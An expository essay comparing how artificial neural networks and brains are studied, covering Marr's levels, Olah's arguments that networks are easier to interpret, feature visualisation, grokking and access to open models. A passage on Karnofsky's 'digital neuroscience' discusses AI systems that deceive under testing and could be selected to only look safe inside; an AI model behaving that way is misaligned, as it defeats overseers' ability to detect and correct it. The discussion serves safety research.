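# Studying artificial neural networks with the methods of cognitive science and neuroscience, and whether they are easier to understand than the brain

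## Brains, artificial networks and what it means to understand them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating elements with adjustable connections between them. These networks recognise images, translate, play games and, as large language models, write text and carry out tasks on a computer. The engineers who build a network can read every number inside it, but they still cannot explain how it does most of what it does. Neuroscientists and psychologists have faced a similar problem for much longer, so a growing number of researchers now study networks with methods from those fields, including behavioural experiments, recordings, deliberate damage and wiring diagrams. Many of them expect networks to be easier to understand than brains because every part of a network can be inspected. Whether they are right depends on what networks and brains are, and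 on what counts as understanding them.

### Units, weights and training

The calculating elements are *units*. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its *activation*. The units in the image-recognition network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took apart follow a rule of this form:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

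Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.4, and a constant of zero, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1.2, so the activation is 1.2. If the last weight were −0.4, the sum would be −1.2 and the activation would be zero. A positive weight lets one unit excite another, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the other. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Language models also have other components, chiefly *attention*, which lets the calculation at one word use information from the words before it.

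Nobody types in the weights. They start out as random numbers, and *training* adjusts them. For a language model the raw material is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The network assigns a probability $p$ to the token that in fact comes next, and the training program computes a penalty, $L = -\log p$. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, a probability of one in a hundred about 4.6. The program then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the penalty, and makes that change:

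$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. After an enormous number of such steps the network predicts text well. Developers usually then train it further, to answer questions and to act.

### Neurons, synapses and the sizes involved

A neuron is a living cell that receives signals from other neurons. When their combined effect pushes its voltage past a threshold, it sends a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse, down a long fibre. Neurons meet at synapses. *Gap junctions*, a review of gap junction research in a small worm, describes two types. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance that crosses a narrow gap and acts on receptors on the other side. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels join the two cells directly. Units and weights resemble neurons and synapses because the inventors of artificial networks had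 neurons in mind, but the resemblance is loose. A weight is one number, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse (Jonas and Kording, 2017, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*).

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and one of the few nervous systems that anybody has mapped completely. The synapse count differs between reconstructions. The map used in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* contains 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, while the one used in *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* contains 20,589 chemical synapses.

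Even the number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. He calculated that four brains are only enough to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and its results put the average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges do not overlap, and there is no clear explanation for the difference. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses for each neuron of the cortex and a total of about 150 trillion.

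DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient example of a current language model because its maker, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has published its dimensions. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, in 61 layers. Each layer contains 385 small sub-networks called "experts", each with 3,072 units, so the experts alone have about 72 million units. Each token is processed by only seven experts per layer, using about 1.3 million of those units and 49 billion of the model's parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*.

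V4-Pro has roughly a thousandth as many units as a human brain has neurons, and about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. It has more than 200,000 times as many units as the worm has neurons. These ratios compare unlike things and should not carry much weight, but they do show that nobody will understand such a model by looking at its parts one at a time.

### Why the builders do not know

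People have to discover how artificial neural networks work, even though they built them. The engineers of V4-Pro chose the 61 layers, the 385 experts, the training text and the penalty, but training set the values of its 1.6 trillion parameters. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Nobody decided what each parameter should do or left comments explaining it, as a programmer can for each line of an ordinary program.

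Size makes this worse, but networks were opaque well before they reached their present scale. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, used the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers and 60 million parameters. Researchers had complete access to its connections and activations but still lacked a theory of how and why it worked. People often call such a system a "black box", which is a little misleading because researchers can look inside it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use the term for any model whose operations a person cannot interpret just by inspecting it, so a network can be a black box even when all its weights are visible.

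### Marr's three levels

To explain what a full printout of the weights leaves out, brain scientists most often turn to David Marr, who worked on human and machine vision. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that an information-processing device raises three different questions, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The first question is what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. Marr uses the example of a cash register, and explains why it adds rather than multiplies by starting from what shoppers would accept. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the shopper with as much money as she began with. Together these conditions define addition, so they explain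 why the register adds without describing how it represents numbers. Marr called this the level of *computational theory*.

The second question is how the computation is done. The answer includes a *representation*, which is a scheme for writing the numbers down, and an *algorithm*, which is a procedure that works on them. To add 27 and 15 in decimal numerals, we add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1, then add 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 42. In binary, the same sum is 11011 plus 1111, which gives 101010 through a different series of carries. In Roman numerals it is XXVII plus XV, and the carrying rule is no use. The choice of representation matters because each scheme makes some information explicit and makes the rest harder to extract. In decimal, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to see whether it is a power of two, and in binary the reverse is true. Much of the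 research on networks is a search for representations in this sense.

The third question concerns the physical parts. Transistors can carry a digit, and so can gears, and so can a child with a pencil.

Marr thought that the three levels constrain one another only loosely. A complete list of the transistors does not show that the machine adds, and knowing that it adds does not settle whether it works in decimal or binary. Different kinds of evidence also bear on different levels. Marr warned against inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons before one knows what information the system needs to represent. To infer algorithms, he put more trust in behaviour at the limits of performance, since different algorithms fail in different ways. For example, a program that returns 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2 almost certainly stores its numbers in binary, which would be harder to infer from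 its correct answers. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes because of evidence of this kind.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to language models with an example from grammar. A claim at the first level is that the model completes sentences grammatically. A claim at the second is that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match. A claim at the third is that particular units encode whether the subject is singular or plural. A researcher can establish any one of these claims without the other two.

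Marr's levels can also be applied to a network by calling its activations the representation and its multiplying and adding the algorithm. This is true, but Davies and Khakzar rightly call it trivial, because it omits what the activations stand for and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. The weights answer Marr's third question, about implementation, almost completely. The second, about representation and algorithm, remains open. Part of the first, about the problem being solved, often does too, because "predict the next token" describes what the training rewarded but not which problems the network came to solve in order to do it.

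### Repairing it and replacing a part

Researchers can sort explanations with Marr's levels, but they cannot judge from the levels alone whether an explanation is good enough. Some have preferred a practical test.

One test of understanding a system is whether you can repair it. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) proposed this test, half as satire, in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* He imagined his colleagues working on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, remove them one at a time, and name the important ones. This might be enough if the fault was a burnt component that they could replace. But a radio also has parts that somebody must tune, and the catalogue would not help them find a badly tuned part, which looks the same and has the same connections as a well tuned one. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would manage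 because he has a circuit diagram with quantities in it. Artificial networks present the same difficulty, because their parts do not burn out and any fault in their behaviour comes from the tuning.

Another test of understanding is whether we know a part well enough to replace it. Jonas and Kording, who tried the methods of neuroscience on a video-game chip, say we understand a brain region when we can specify its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other so exactly that a synthetic part could take its place. Some engineers are attempting this for parts of the sensory and memory systems. Researchers have gone further with artificial networks, though on a small scale. After studying a group of units that respond to curves in images, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a substitute by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

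Someone can pass either test on a network without understanding it. A developer can often repair bad behaviour with more training and learn nothing about its cause. One could also replace a layer with another trained network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, but the replacement would be a black box too. The hand-set weights count as evidence of understanding because people chose them for stated reasons. Both tests must therefore also require that the person doing the work can say beforehand why it should succeed, which raises Marr's question about the algorithm again.

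### How the two fields met

Neuroscience and the study of artificial networks have influenced each other for decades. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and looked for the stimulus that made each one fire. Some, called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular place in the visual field. This work, which earned a Nobel Prize, made it standard to describe a neuron by its *receptive field*, the region or pattern of stimulation that drives it. The work also influenced engineering. Barrett and colleagues recount that the visual system inspired the convolutional networks that later came to dominate computer vision. When Zeiler and Fergus looked inside such a network in 2014, they found edge detectors in its early layers.

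A cell-by-cell description assumes that each cell stands for one thing. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators explored the alternative, a *distributed representation*, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, roughly as "large", "furry" and "tame" each help to pick out several animals. Hinton showed in the same year that a network could learn such patterns from examples. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman found a way to read them in a recurrent network, which takes in a sentence word by word and feeds its own previous activations back in at each step. He used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most, and tracked the network's state along those directions as the words came in. Neuroscientists now do much the same with recordings from large populations of neurons.

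According to Barez and colleagues, systematic work followed in the second half of the 2010s, when many groups trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, to see whether they could extract facts such as a word's grammatical category from a layer's activations. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, at OpenAI, announced the *circuits* programme, which rested on three claims that they called speculative. The first was that networks represent *features*, properties of the input such as a curve or a dog's ear, as directions in the space of activations. The second was that weights link features into circuits that people can read as algorithms, so that a car detector, for instance, draws on detectors for wheels and windows. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues borrowed several tests from visual neuroscience and compared their ambition to that of the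 first microscopists.

This became the core of what researchers now call *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. From 2022, researchers applied it to small networks trained on arithmetic and to language models, where they studied how a model continues a repeated sequence or identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. By mid-2024 they were using *sparse autoencoders* on models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The method descends from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to try to explain the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found.

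Davies and Khakzar think deep learning research is repeating psychology's past. In the 1950s, behaviourists held that a science of the mind needed only stimulus and response. In the 1960s, cognitive psychologists brought back internal representations because behaviourism could not account for language or working memory. Davies and Khakzar consider most deep learning research still behaviourist. The parallel is fair up to a point, but cognitive psychologists had to infer internal processes from behaviour, while a researcher who has a network's weights can examine them directly.

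That difference is the reason for optimism. A neuroscientist observes only a small sample of a brain's cells, can rarely silence exactly one of them, and has no full record of the animal's experience. These limits don't apply to a network whose weights and training data are available. But the network still has a great many parts, listing them does not explain what algorithm they carry out, and researchers still disagree about what an explanation has to achieve.

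## Why a trained network should be easier to study than a brain

Chris Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI until the end of 2020 and then helped start the AI company Anthropic. In March 2021 he posted a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. He admitted to knowing little about neuroscience but said he was often struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he gave six reasons. He argued that brilliant people had studied the brain for decades and had only started to understand it, so anyone who wanted faster progress on networks should use every advantage they had.

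Olah was writing mainly about image classifiers, especially InceptionV1, a 2014 network. Some of his reasons apply better than others to the large language models of 2026.

### Recording every unit and reading every weight

A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. A researcher studying a network can record how every unit responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and the units do not tire. If the first experiment was the wrong one, the researcher can run another on the same, unchanged units.

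This is still true of a language model, although the volume of data becomes a problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 1.3 million of its expert units on each token. At two bytes per activation, recording those units over a million tokens, roughly eight novels, takes about 2.6 terabytes. Many laboratories could store that, but a recording over a trillion tokens would be a million times larger. Researchers also can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ inputs of just ten tokens. They have to choose the stimuli, as neuroscientists do, and can miss an important one.

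The second advantage Olah gives is that researchers can see a network's weights as well as its connections. A neuroscientist with a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, would still not know whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. In an artificial network the weights show both, and Olah thought a patient reader could read algorithms directly off them.

In an interview later that year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah guessed that the largest circuit anybody had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions, and V4-Pro has 32 million times as many as that circuit. Researchers have since traced computations in much larger models, though less completely. Olah hoped repetition within networks would reduce the work, because a researcher who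 understands one unit in a family of near-copies more or less understands the rest. He also thought people might put a great deal of labour into checking a network if the stakes were high enough.

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, later compared a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. A compiled program contains every instruction, but it usually lacks the names the programmer used to indicate what each variable meant.

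### Weight-tying, and what size does to "study every unit"

The third advantage is *weight-tying*. Image networks such as InceptionV1 are *convolutional*, which means they apply the same small detector at every position in the image. All the copies of a detector have the same weights, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimated that this often cuts the number of different units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He estimated that the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the human cortex to process what the eyes see, has about 150 million neurons. He put early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, at about 1,000 units, which is few enough for people to study every one.

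The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage. The first layer of InceptionV1 applies 64 different detectors at each of 112 × 112 positions, so it has 64 units by Olah's count but about 800,000 if every position is counted separately, as in the figure for V1. The network still has an advantage because its copies of each detector are identical by construction, whereas a neuroscientist who has characterised one edge-detecting cell cannot assume that the cell next to it has the same connections.

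Weight-tying helps only partly with language models. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, networks built around attention, and a transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a prompt of a million tokens involves no more units to understand than a prompt of ten. But the layers generally do not share weights with one another, and neither do the experts within a layer. V4-Pro still has about 72 million different expert units, or 72,000 times Olah's thousand. Knowing that the copies are identical is also less informative here. A curve detector in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, whereas a unit working on the five-hundredth word may be responding to information that attention has copied from any of the words before it.

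At ten minutes a unit, one person working full time could look at 1,000 units in about a month, but 72 million would take around 6,000 years. Researchers can have other AI systems describe the units, but somebody still has to check whether the descriptions are right. Barez and colleagues count automation among the field's six main orientations, though they also propose guardrails for it.

### Making a stimulus to order

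A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting whole heads, ears, partings in the fur, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. Olah considered working out which one it detects to be among the hardest problems in his work, because researchers may not think of the right hypothesis, and then they cannot test it. The fourth advantage he gives is *feature visualisation*, a technique in which the researcher constructs a stimulus instead of choosing one.

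The procedure begins with an image of random noise. A program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is a small step size. This is much like the arithmetic of training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. If only an eye appears, the unit probably responds to eyes, and if a whole head appears with everything in the right place, it probably responds to heads.

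Nobody can calculate the derivative of a living neuron's response with respect to an image. Some neuroscientists instead train a network to predict the neuron's responses, then optimise an image to raise the predicted response. Olah worried that the image might contain features that raise the predicted response without affecting the neuron.

According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), which compared the main versions of the technique, the basic procedure produces noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. To get recognisable pictures, researchers add constraints. They may penalise fine detail, shift and rotate the image at each step so that only robust patterns survive, or use a second network to keep the image realistic. Stronger constraints make it harder to tell how much of the picture comes from the unit.

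A single picture can mislead as well. For one unit, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several varied pictures for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. A photograph of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture also activated the unit. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single units may be the wrong thing to describe.

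Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these artificial images in the same way as photographs. They used the last layer of an ordinary InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as crocodiles. If an artificial crocodile and photographs of crocodiles excite that unit for the same reasons, they should also excite similar units in earlier layers. The researchers scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the artificial images scored roughly 0, which means that an artificial crocodile was about as similar to a photograph of a crocodile as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

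Geirhos and colleagues also found units that were never active on any training photograph. These were 2 to 4 per cent of the units in three networks of the widely used ResNet family, but only 11 units in InceptionV1. Visualisations of detectors that were inactive at every position in the image looked as meaningful as any others. So a visualisation can show what would activate a unit even if the network never uses that unit on real images.

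A unit's function also depends on where its output goes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network in which Lehky and Sejnowski found units that looked like edge detectors. The units' outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

I think Olah's claim survives in a narrower form.

The constructed image does cause the activation, but photographs may not cause it in the same way. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* concluded that the method conveys causes less well than people had thought. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that the visualisations mislead, though they do not regard the method as a dead end.

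Language models add a further obstacle because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make the word "dog" slightly more like "wolf" and still have a word. Researchers can optimise the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any token. They therefore rely more on searching real text for examples, which brings back the problem of correlated causes.

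### Changing the network, and calculating the effect of a change

The fifth advantage Olah lists is that researchers can intervene freely in a network. Neuroscientists have *optogenetics*, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can silence them or make them fire, but Barrett and colleagues noted in 2019 that silencing exactly one neuron was still technically difficult. In a network, researchers can set any unit to zero or any other value, or change a single weight, with a line of code. Olah mentions researchers who removed the trees from generated images by switching off units, and others who made a game-playing network unable to detect one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

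Such edits are just as easy in a current model for anyone who has the weights. But parts can act together or stand in for one another, so testing them one at a time may not be enough, and V4-Pro's expert units form about 2.6 quadrillion pairs to test.

Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can usually calculate *gradients* for a network, a remedy that Olah's list omits although feature visualisation depends on it. A gradient shows how a very small change in each weight or activation would affect the output. A program can compute all of these effects in a single backward pass through the network, whereas a neuroscientist would have to perturb each neuron separately.

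A gradient is only reliable for predicting the effects of small changes. The unit from the previous section had a sum of −1.2, so its activation was zero. A slight change in any input leaves the activation at zero, so the gradient is zero. But if the first input, which has a weight of 0.5, increases from 2 to 5, the sum rises to 0.3 and the unit becomes active. Researchers use gradients to choose which changes to test, then make those changes and measure the effects.

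Olah also counted the moral difference as a bonus. He cares about animal welfare, and although he accepts that an experiment's benefits can outweigh the suffering it causes, he was glad not to have to make that judgement each time. He noted that experiments on networks don't need an ethics board's approval. Even in 2021, however, he thought it worth asking whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration.

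### Learning histories as evidence

Olah's essay also leaves out how a network came to be the way it is. Barrett and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that researchers can know every stimulus a network has ever received and the learning process that set its weights. Developers can save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training and examine them later. They can also run the training again with one thing changed, and neither is possible with a child.

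Barrett and colleagues describe how Raghu and colleagues used checkpoints to compare each layer's activations during training with those in the finished network. The lower layers settled much earlier than the higher ones, so Raghu and colleagues proposed freezing the lower layers once they have stabilised, to reduce the computation needed for training.

A small network that learned modular addition shows how much a learning history can reveal. Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using about 30 per cent of the possible sums. The network soon got the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. Thousands of training steps later, it rapidly improved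 on the unseen sums until it was almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. The test scores alone suggest that the network learned nothing useful for a long time and then suddenly learned to add.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network was doing. It treats each number as an angle. To combine the angles for $a$ and $b$, it uses products of sines and cosines, as in the school identity

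$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and it then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of the form

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the angles go round the circle. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is correct.

A twelve-hour clock shows why one value of $k$ is not enough. For 9 plus 5 with $k = 1$, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but the wrong answer 3 scores nearly as high, at 0.87. With $k = 5$, the answer 2 still scores 1, but the answer 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores for both values of $k$ gives 2 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of $k$.

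Once they knew the mechanism, they could look for it in the earlier checkpoints. They measured the network's performance with only the trigonometric part of its computation, and its performance on the training sums without that part. Both measures began to change long before the test scores did. The network memorised its sums in roughly the first 1,400 steps. It then built the trigonometric mechanism alongside the memorised table until about step 9,400, and lost the table over the next few thousand steps. It became good at new sums only in this last period. The table disappeared because the training procedure penalised large weights, and the trigonometric method needed less weight to get the same answers.

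A psychologist with only the test scores would have been wrong about when the network learned. Researchers can then test the explanation by retraining the network, for instance with a weaker penalty or more of the sums. The network was tiny and the researchers already knew the mathematics of the task, which helped a great deal.

Training is much harder to repeat for a large model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train. A chip that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 180 years to repeat this once. Companies also seldom publish checkpoints or training data for their strongest models. EleutherAI published both for Pythia, a family of smaller language models released in 2023, with 154 checkpoints for each model.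 For most leading models, only the developer has the complete learning history that Barrett and colleagues described.

### Many laboratories, one model

Olah's sixth advantage is that different researchers can study exactly the same network. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, colleagues elsewhere cannot examine it, and the neuroscientist will soon lose access to it too, because electrodes have to come out and animals die. Olah and his collaborators all knew unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector. When a colleague at another institution posted a picture made with the network, Olah could recognise the units by eye. He described a shared web of thousands of "footholds", units that people understood fairly well and could explore from.

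The weights of the strongest models of 2026 are not public, so only the companies that own these models can record from their units. Outsiders can only send text to models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 and read the replies. An outsider who doubts a company's published finding about its own model therefore cannot repeat the experiment.

Researchers can study open models instead, which are not far behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

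These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that such comparisons run every model in a simple standard set-up, without the software that developers train their models to use.

The four-month lag between closed models and open models of similar ability hardly matters for studying how language models work in general. It matters more for explaining why a particular closed model misbehaved, because the open model is still a different network. Barrett and colleagues cite work on networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights. Groups of units in these networks represented overlapping information, but the individual units differed, so a car detector in one network may have no exact counterpart in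 another.

Even when weights are open, researchers may not all study the same network. InceptionV1 was already about seven years old when Olah praised it as common ground. Epoch AI's table lists three successive versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 line between November 2025 and April 2026, and researchers move to each new version before they have mapped the old one. Size is also a barrier. At half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro's weights alone would fill 800 gigabytes of memory, which is more than many university groups have. A small group can study a smaller open model, but its findings may not hold for the large ones.

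### From access to understanding

Barrett and colleagues saw that researchers who study brains and researchers who study artificial networks share a problem. Both systems pass a stimulus through several stages of many connected elements and produce a useful result, such as a recognised object, and both groups want to know how the stages transform the information. Methods that need only recordings can move between the fields unchanged, and neuroscientists can test new methods of analysis on networks. Methods that need gradients or exact control over every unit are harder to transfer to the brain.

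They also concluded that better instruments for recording and mapping the brain would be necessary but not sufficient, since complete access to artificial networks had not been enough to explain them. This was discouraging for neuroscientists, who would also need better methods of analysis and, eventually, quantitative theories.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has asked what this means for AI safety. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he uses the term *digital neuroscience* for the hope that people will be able to read, and perhaps rewrite, the "digital brains" of AI systems. He cares about this because a deceptive system and an honest one could behave identically under test. He describes four possible outcomes:

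- **Failure.** Networks keep growing and becoming more complex, and digital neuroscience stays about as hard to learn from as human neuroscience. There is no lie detector for AI.
- **Basic mind-reading.** Researchers can tell whether a system is being deceptive or is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. This would at least give early warning.
- **Advanced mind-reading.** They can follow a system's reasoning in detail, find out how a worrying aim arose, and make small adjustments until they can verify that it has gone.
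- **Mind-writing.** They can alter the network directly instead of relying on further trial-and-error training.

Karnofsky offers only rough odds. He expects at least basic mind-reading if transformative AI is several decades away, and puts the chance at around 50/50 if it is less than a decade away. He thinks more ambitious outcomes are less likely but possible. AI systems might help decode other AI systems. He also warns that if developers penalise every system that looks unsafe on the inside, they may select for systems that only look safe.

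In the failure outcome, a developer could still have all of Olah's advantages. They could record every unit and edit every weight, but there would be too much to make sense of. The outcomes also don't have to arrive in order. Researchers could remove the trees from an image without fully understanding how the network drew them, so some crude mind-writing is possible before anyone can read the network's mind.

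In 2026, Olah made his case to neuroscientists at Cosyne, a large annual conference on computational neuroscience. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so this account relies on an attendee's notes in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot work out how language models function, they probably cannot work out the brain either. He told the audience that the next two to three years were the time to influence the impact of AI, and appealed to them to help. One of his worries was that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a possibility he had raised more tentatively in 2021.

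The audience does not seem to have liked the talk, and it applauded an openly antagonistic question. The attendee accepted Olah's technical points but thought he had misjudged his listeners, since many of the scientists who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems had already left for AI research, and those who remained wanted to understand animals and brains. Olah's argument that failure with language models would be a bad sign for neuroscience holds only if networks are easier to understand than brains in every respect that matters. But his six advantages mostly concern access, and do not show that networks are as well organised as brains.

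## Why brains may in some respects be easier

Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain than Olah had to his networks, but they know much more about a brain before they study it than researchers know about a newly trained network. The brain's regions are in familiar places, its functions serve an animal's needs, and human subjects can describe what they see or feel.

### Regions with a common address

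In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions was rewarding to rats. Ten years later Robert Heath reported similar results in people, and researchers have found the effect in every vertebrate they have tested. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, cites these results to argue that brains are surprisingly readable. It asks the reader to imagine alien AI systems, each trained separately on data that no longer exist. Nobody can pause or copy them. The investigators have 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per system, each much larger than the circuits it is meant to measure. Neuroscientists found the reward signal in brains, in roughly the same place each time, but progress on artificial networks would give little reason to expect the investigators to do the same with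 the AI systems.

Brains share a layout, so a neuroscientist who finds something in one brain knows roughly where to look in the next. Genes control most of the long-range wiring, which forms before birth, so the visual cortex is at the back of everybody's head. The substantia nigra, a small region involved in movement and reward, also has a recognisable counterpart in other species.

Units in separately trained networks have no such address. Suppose that two units in one layer have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that a unit in the next layer gives them weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. It receives

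$$v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 = v_2a_2 + v_1a_1$$

so the first two units could swap places, taking their weights with them, and the network would behave exactly as before. Three units can stand in six equivalent orders. For the 3,072 units in a single expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the number of orders has more than 9,000 digits. Which one training arrives at depends on the random starting weights.

Knowing a brain region's location only tells a neuroscientist where to look, and individual neurons don't always have known locations. Each of the 302 neurons in the worm C. elegans has a name and a known position, but a single neuron in one person's cortex has no identifiable counterpart in another's. Artificial networks also have some rough organization. Edge detectors appear in the early layers of image networks, separately trained networks often develop similar representations, and researchers have located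 units in language models that respond selectively to language. Olah also pointed out that copies of the same trained network match unit for unit.

### What evolution and the body suggest

What we know about animals and their brains rules out most conceivable hypotheses about what a brain region is for. Animals have to find food, avoid predators and, in many species, get on with others of their kind. A region that receives fibres from the eye probably has something to do with vision. Brains also have limited energy, and *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* suggests that this favours concentrated computations over long or widespread ones. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, add that evolution has strongly constrained human behaviour so that people can learn from society and take part in it. By contrast, a unit in a language model might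 respond to anything that people write about.

On the other hand, developers know exactly what they trained a network to do, because they wrote its loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Nobody has an equivalent formula for the brain, and Mineault and colleagues list inferring the brain's loss functions among their proposals for future research. Evolutionary reasoning can also mislead researchers. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. A researcher who considered only what our distant ancestors needed would have had no reason to look for it.

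For brains and networks alike, knowing the purpose doesn't reveal the mechanism, which is why Marr kept the two questions apart.

### Asking the subject

People who study human brains have human brains themselves, so they can look at the picture they are showing a volunteer and draw on their own experience to form hypotheses. They can also ask the volunteer what she noticed, or ask her for labelled examples. To calibrate a lie detector, for example, they can have a volunteer in a brain scanner tell a few truths and a few lies, then look for differences in the recordings.

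*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* cites accuracies of about 75 per cent for lie detection with brain scans, even in relatively pessimistic studies, though its author was very unsure of the results. Even if that figure is right, such a detector would not be much use for catching rare lies. Suppose 20 of 2,000 statements are lies, and the detector misjudges a quarter of the lies and a quarter of the truths. It would catch 15 lies but also flag 495 true statements, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged statements would be lies.

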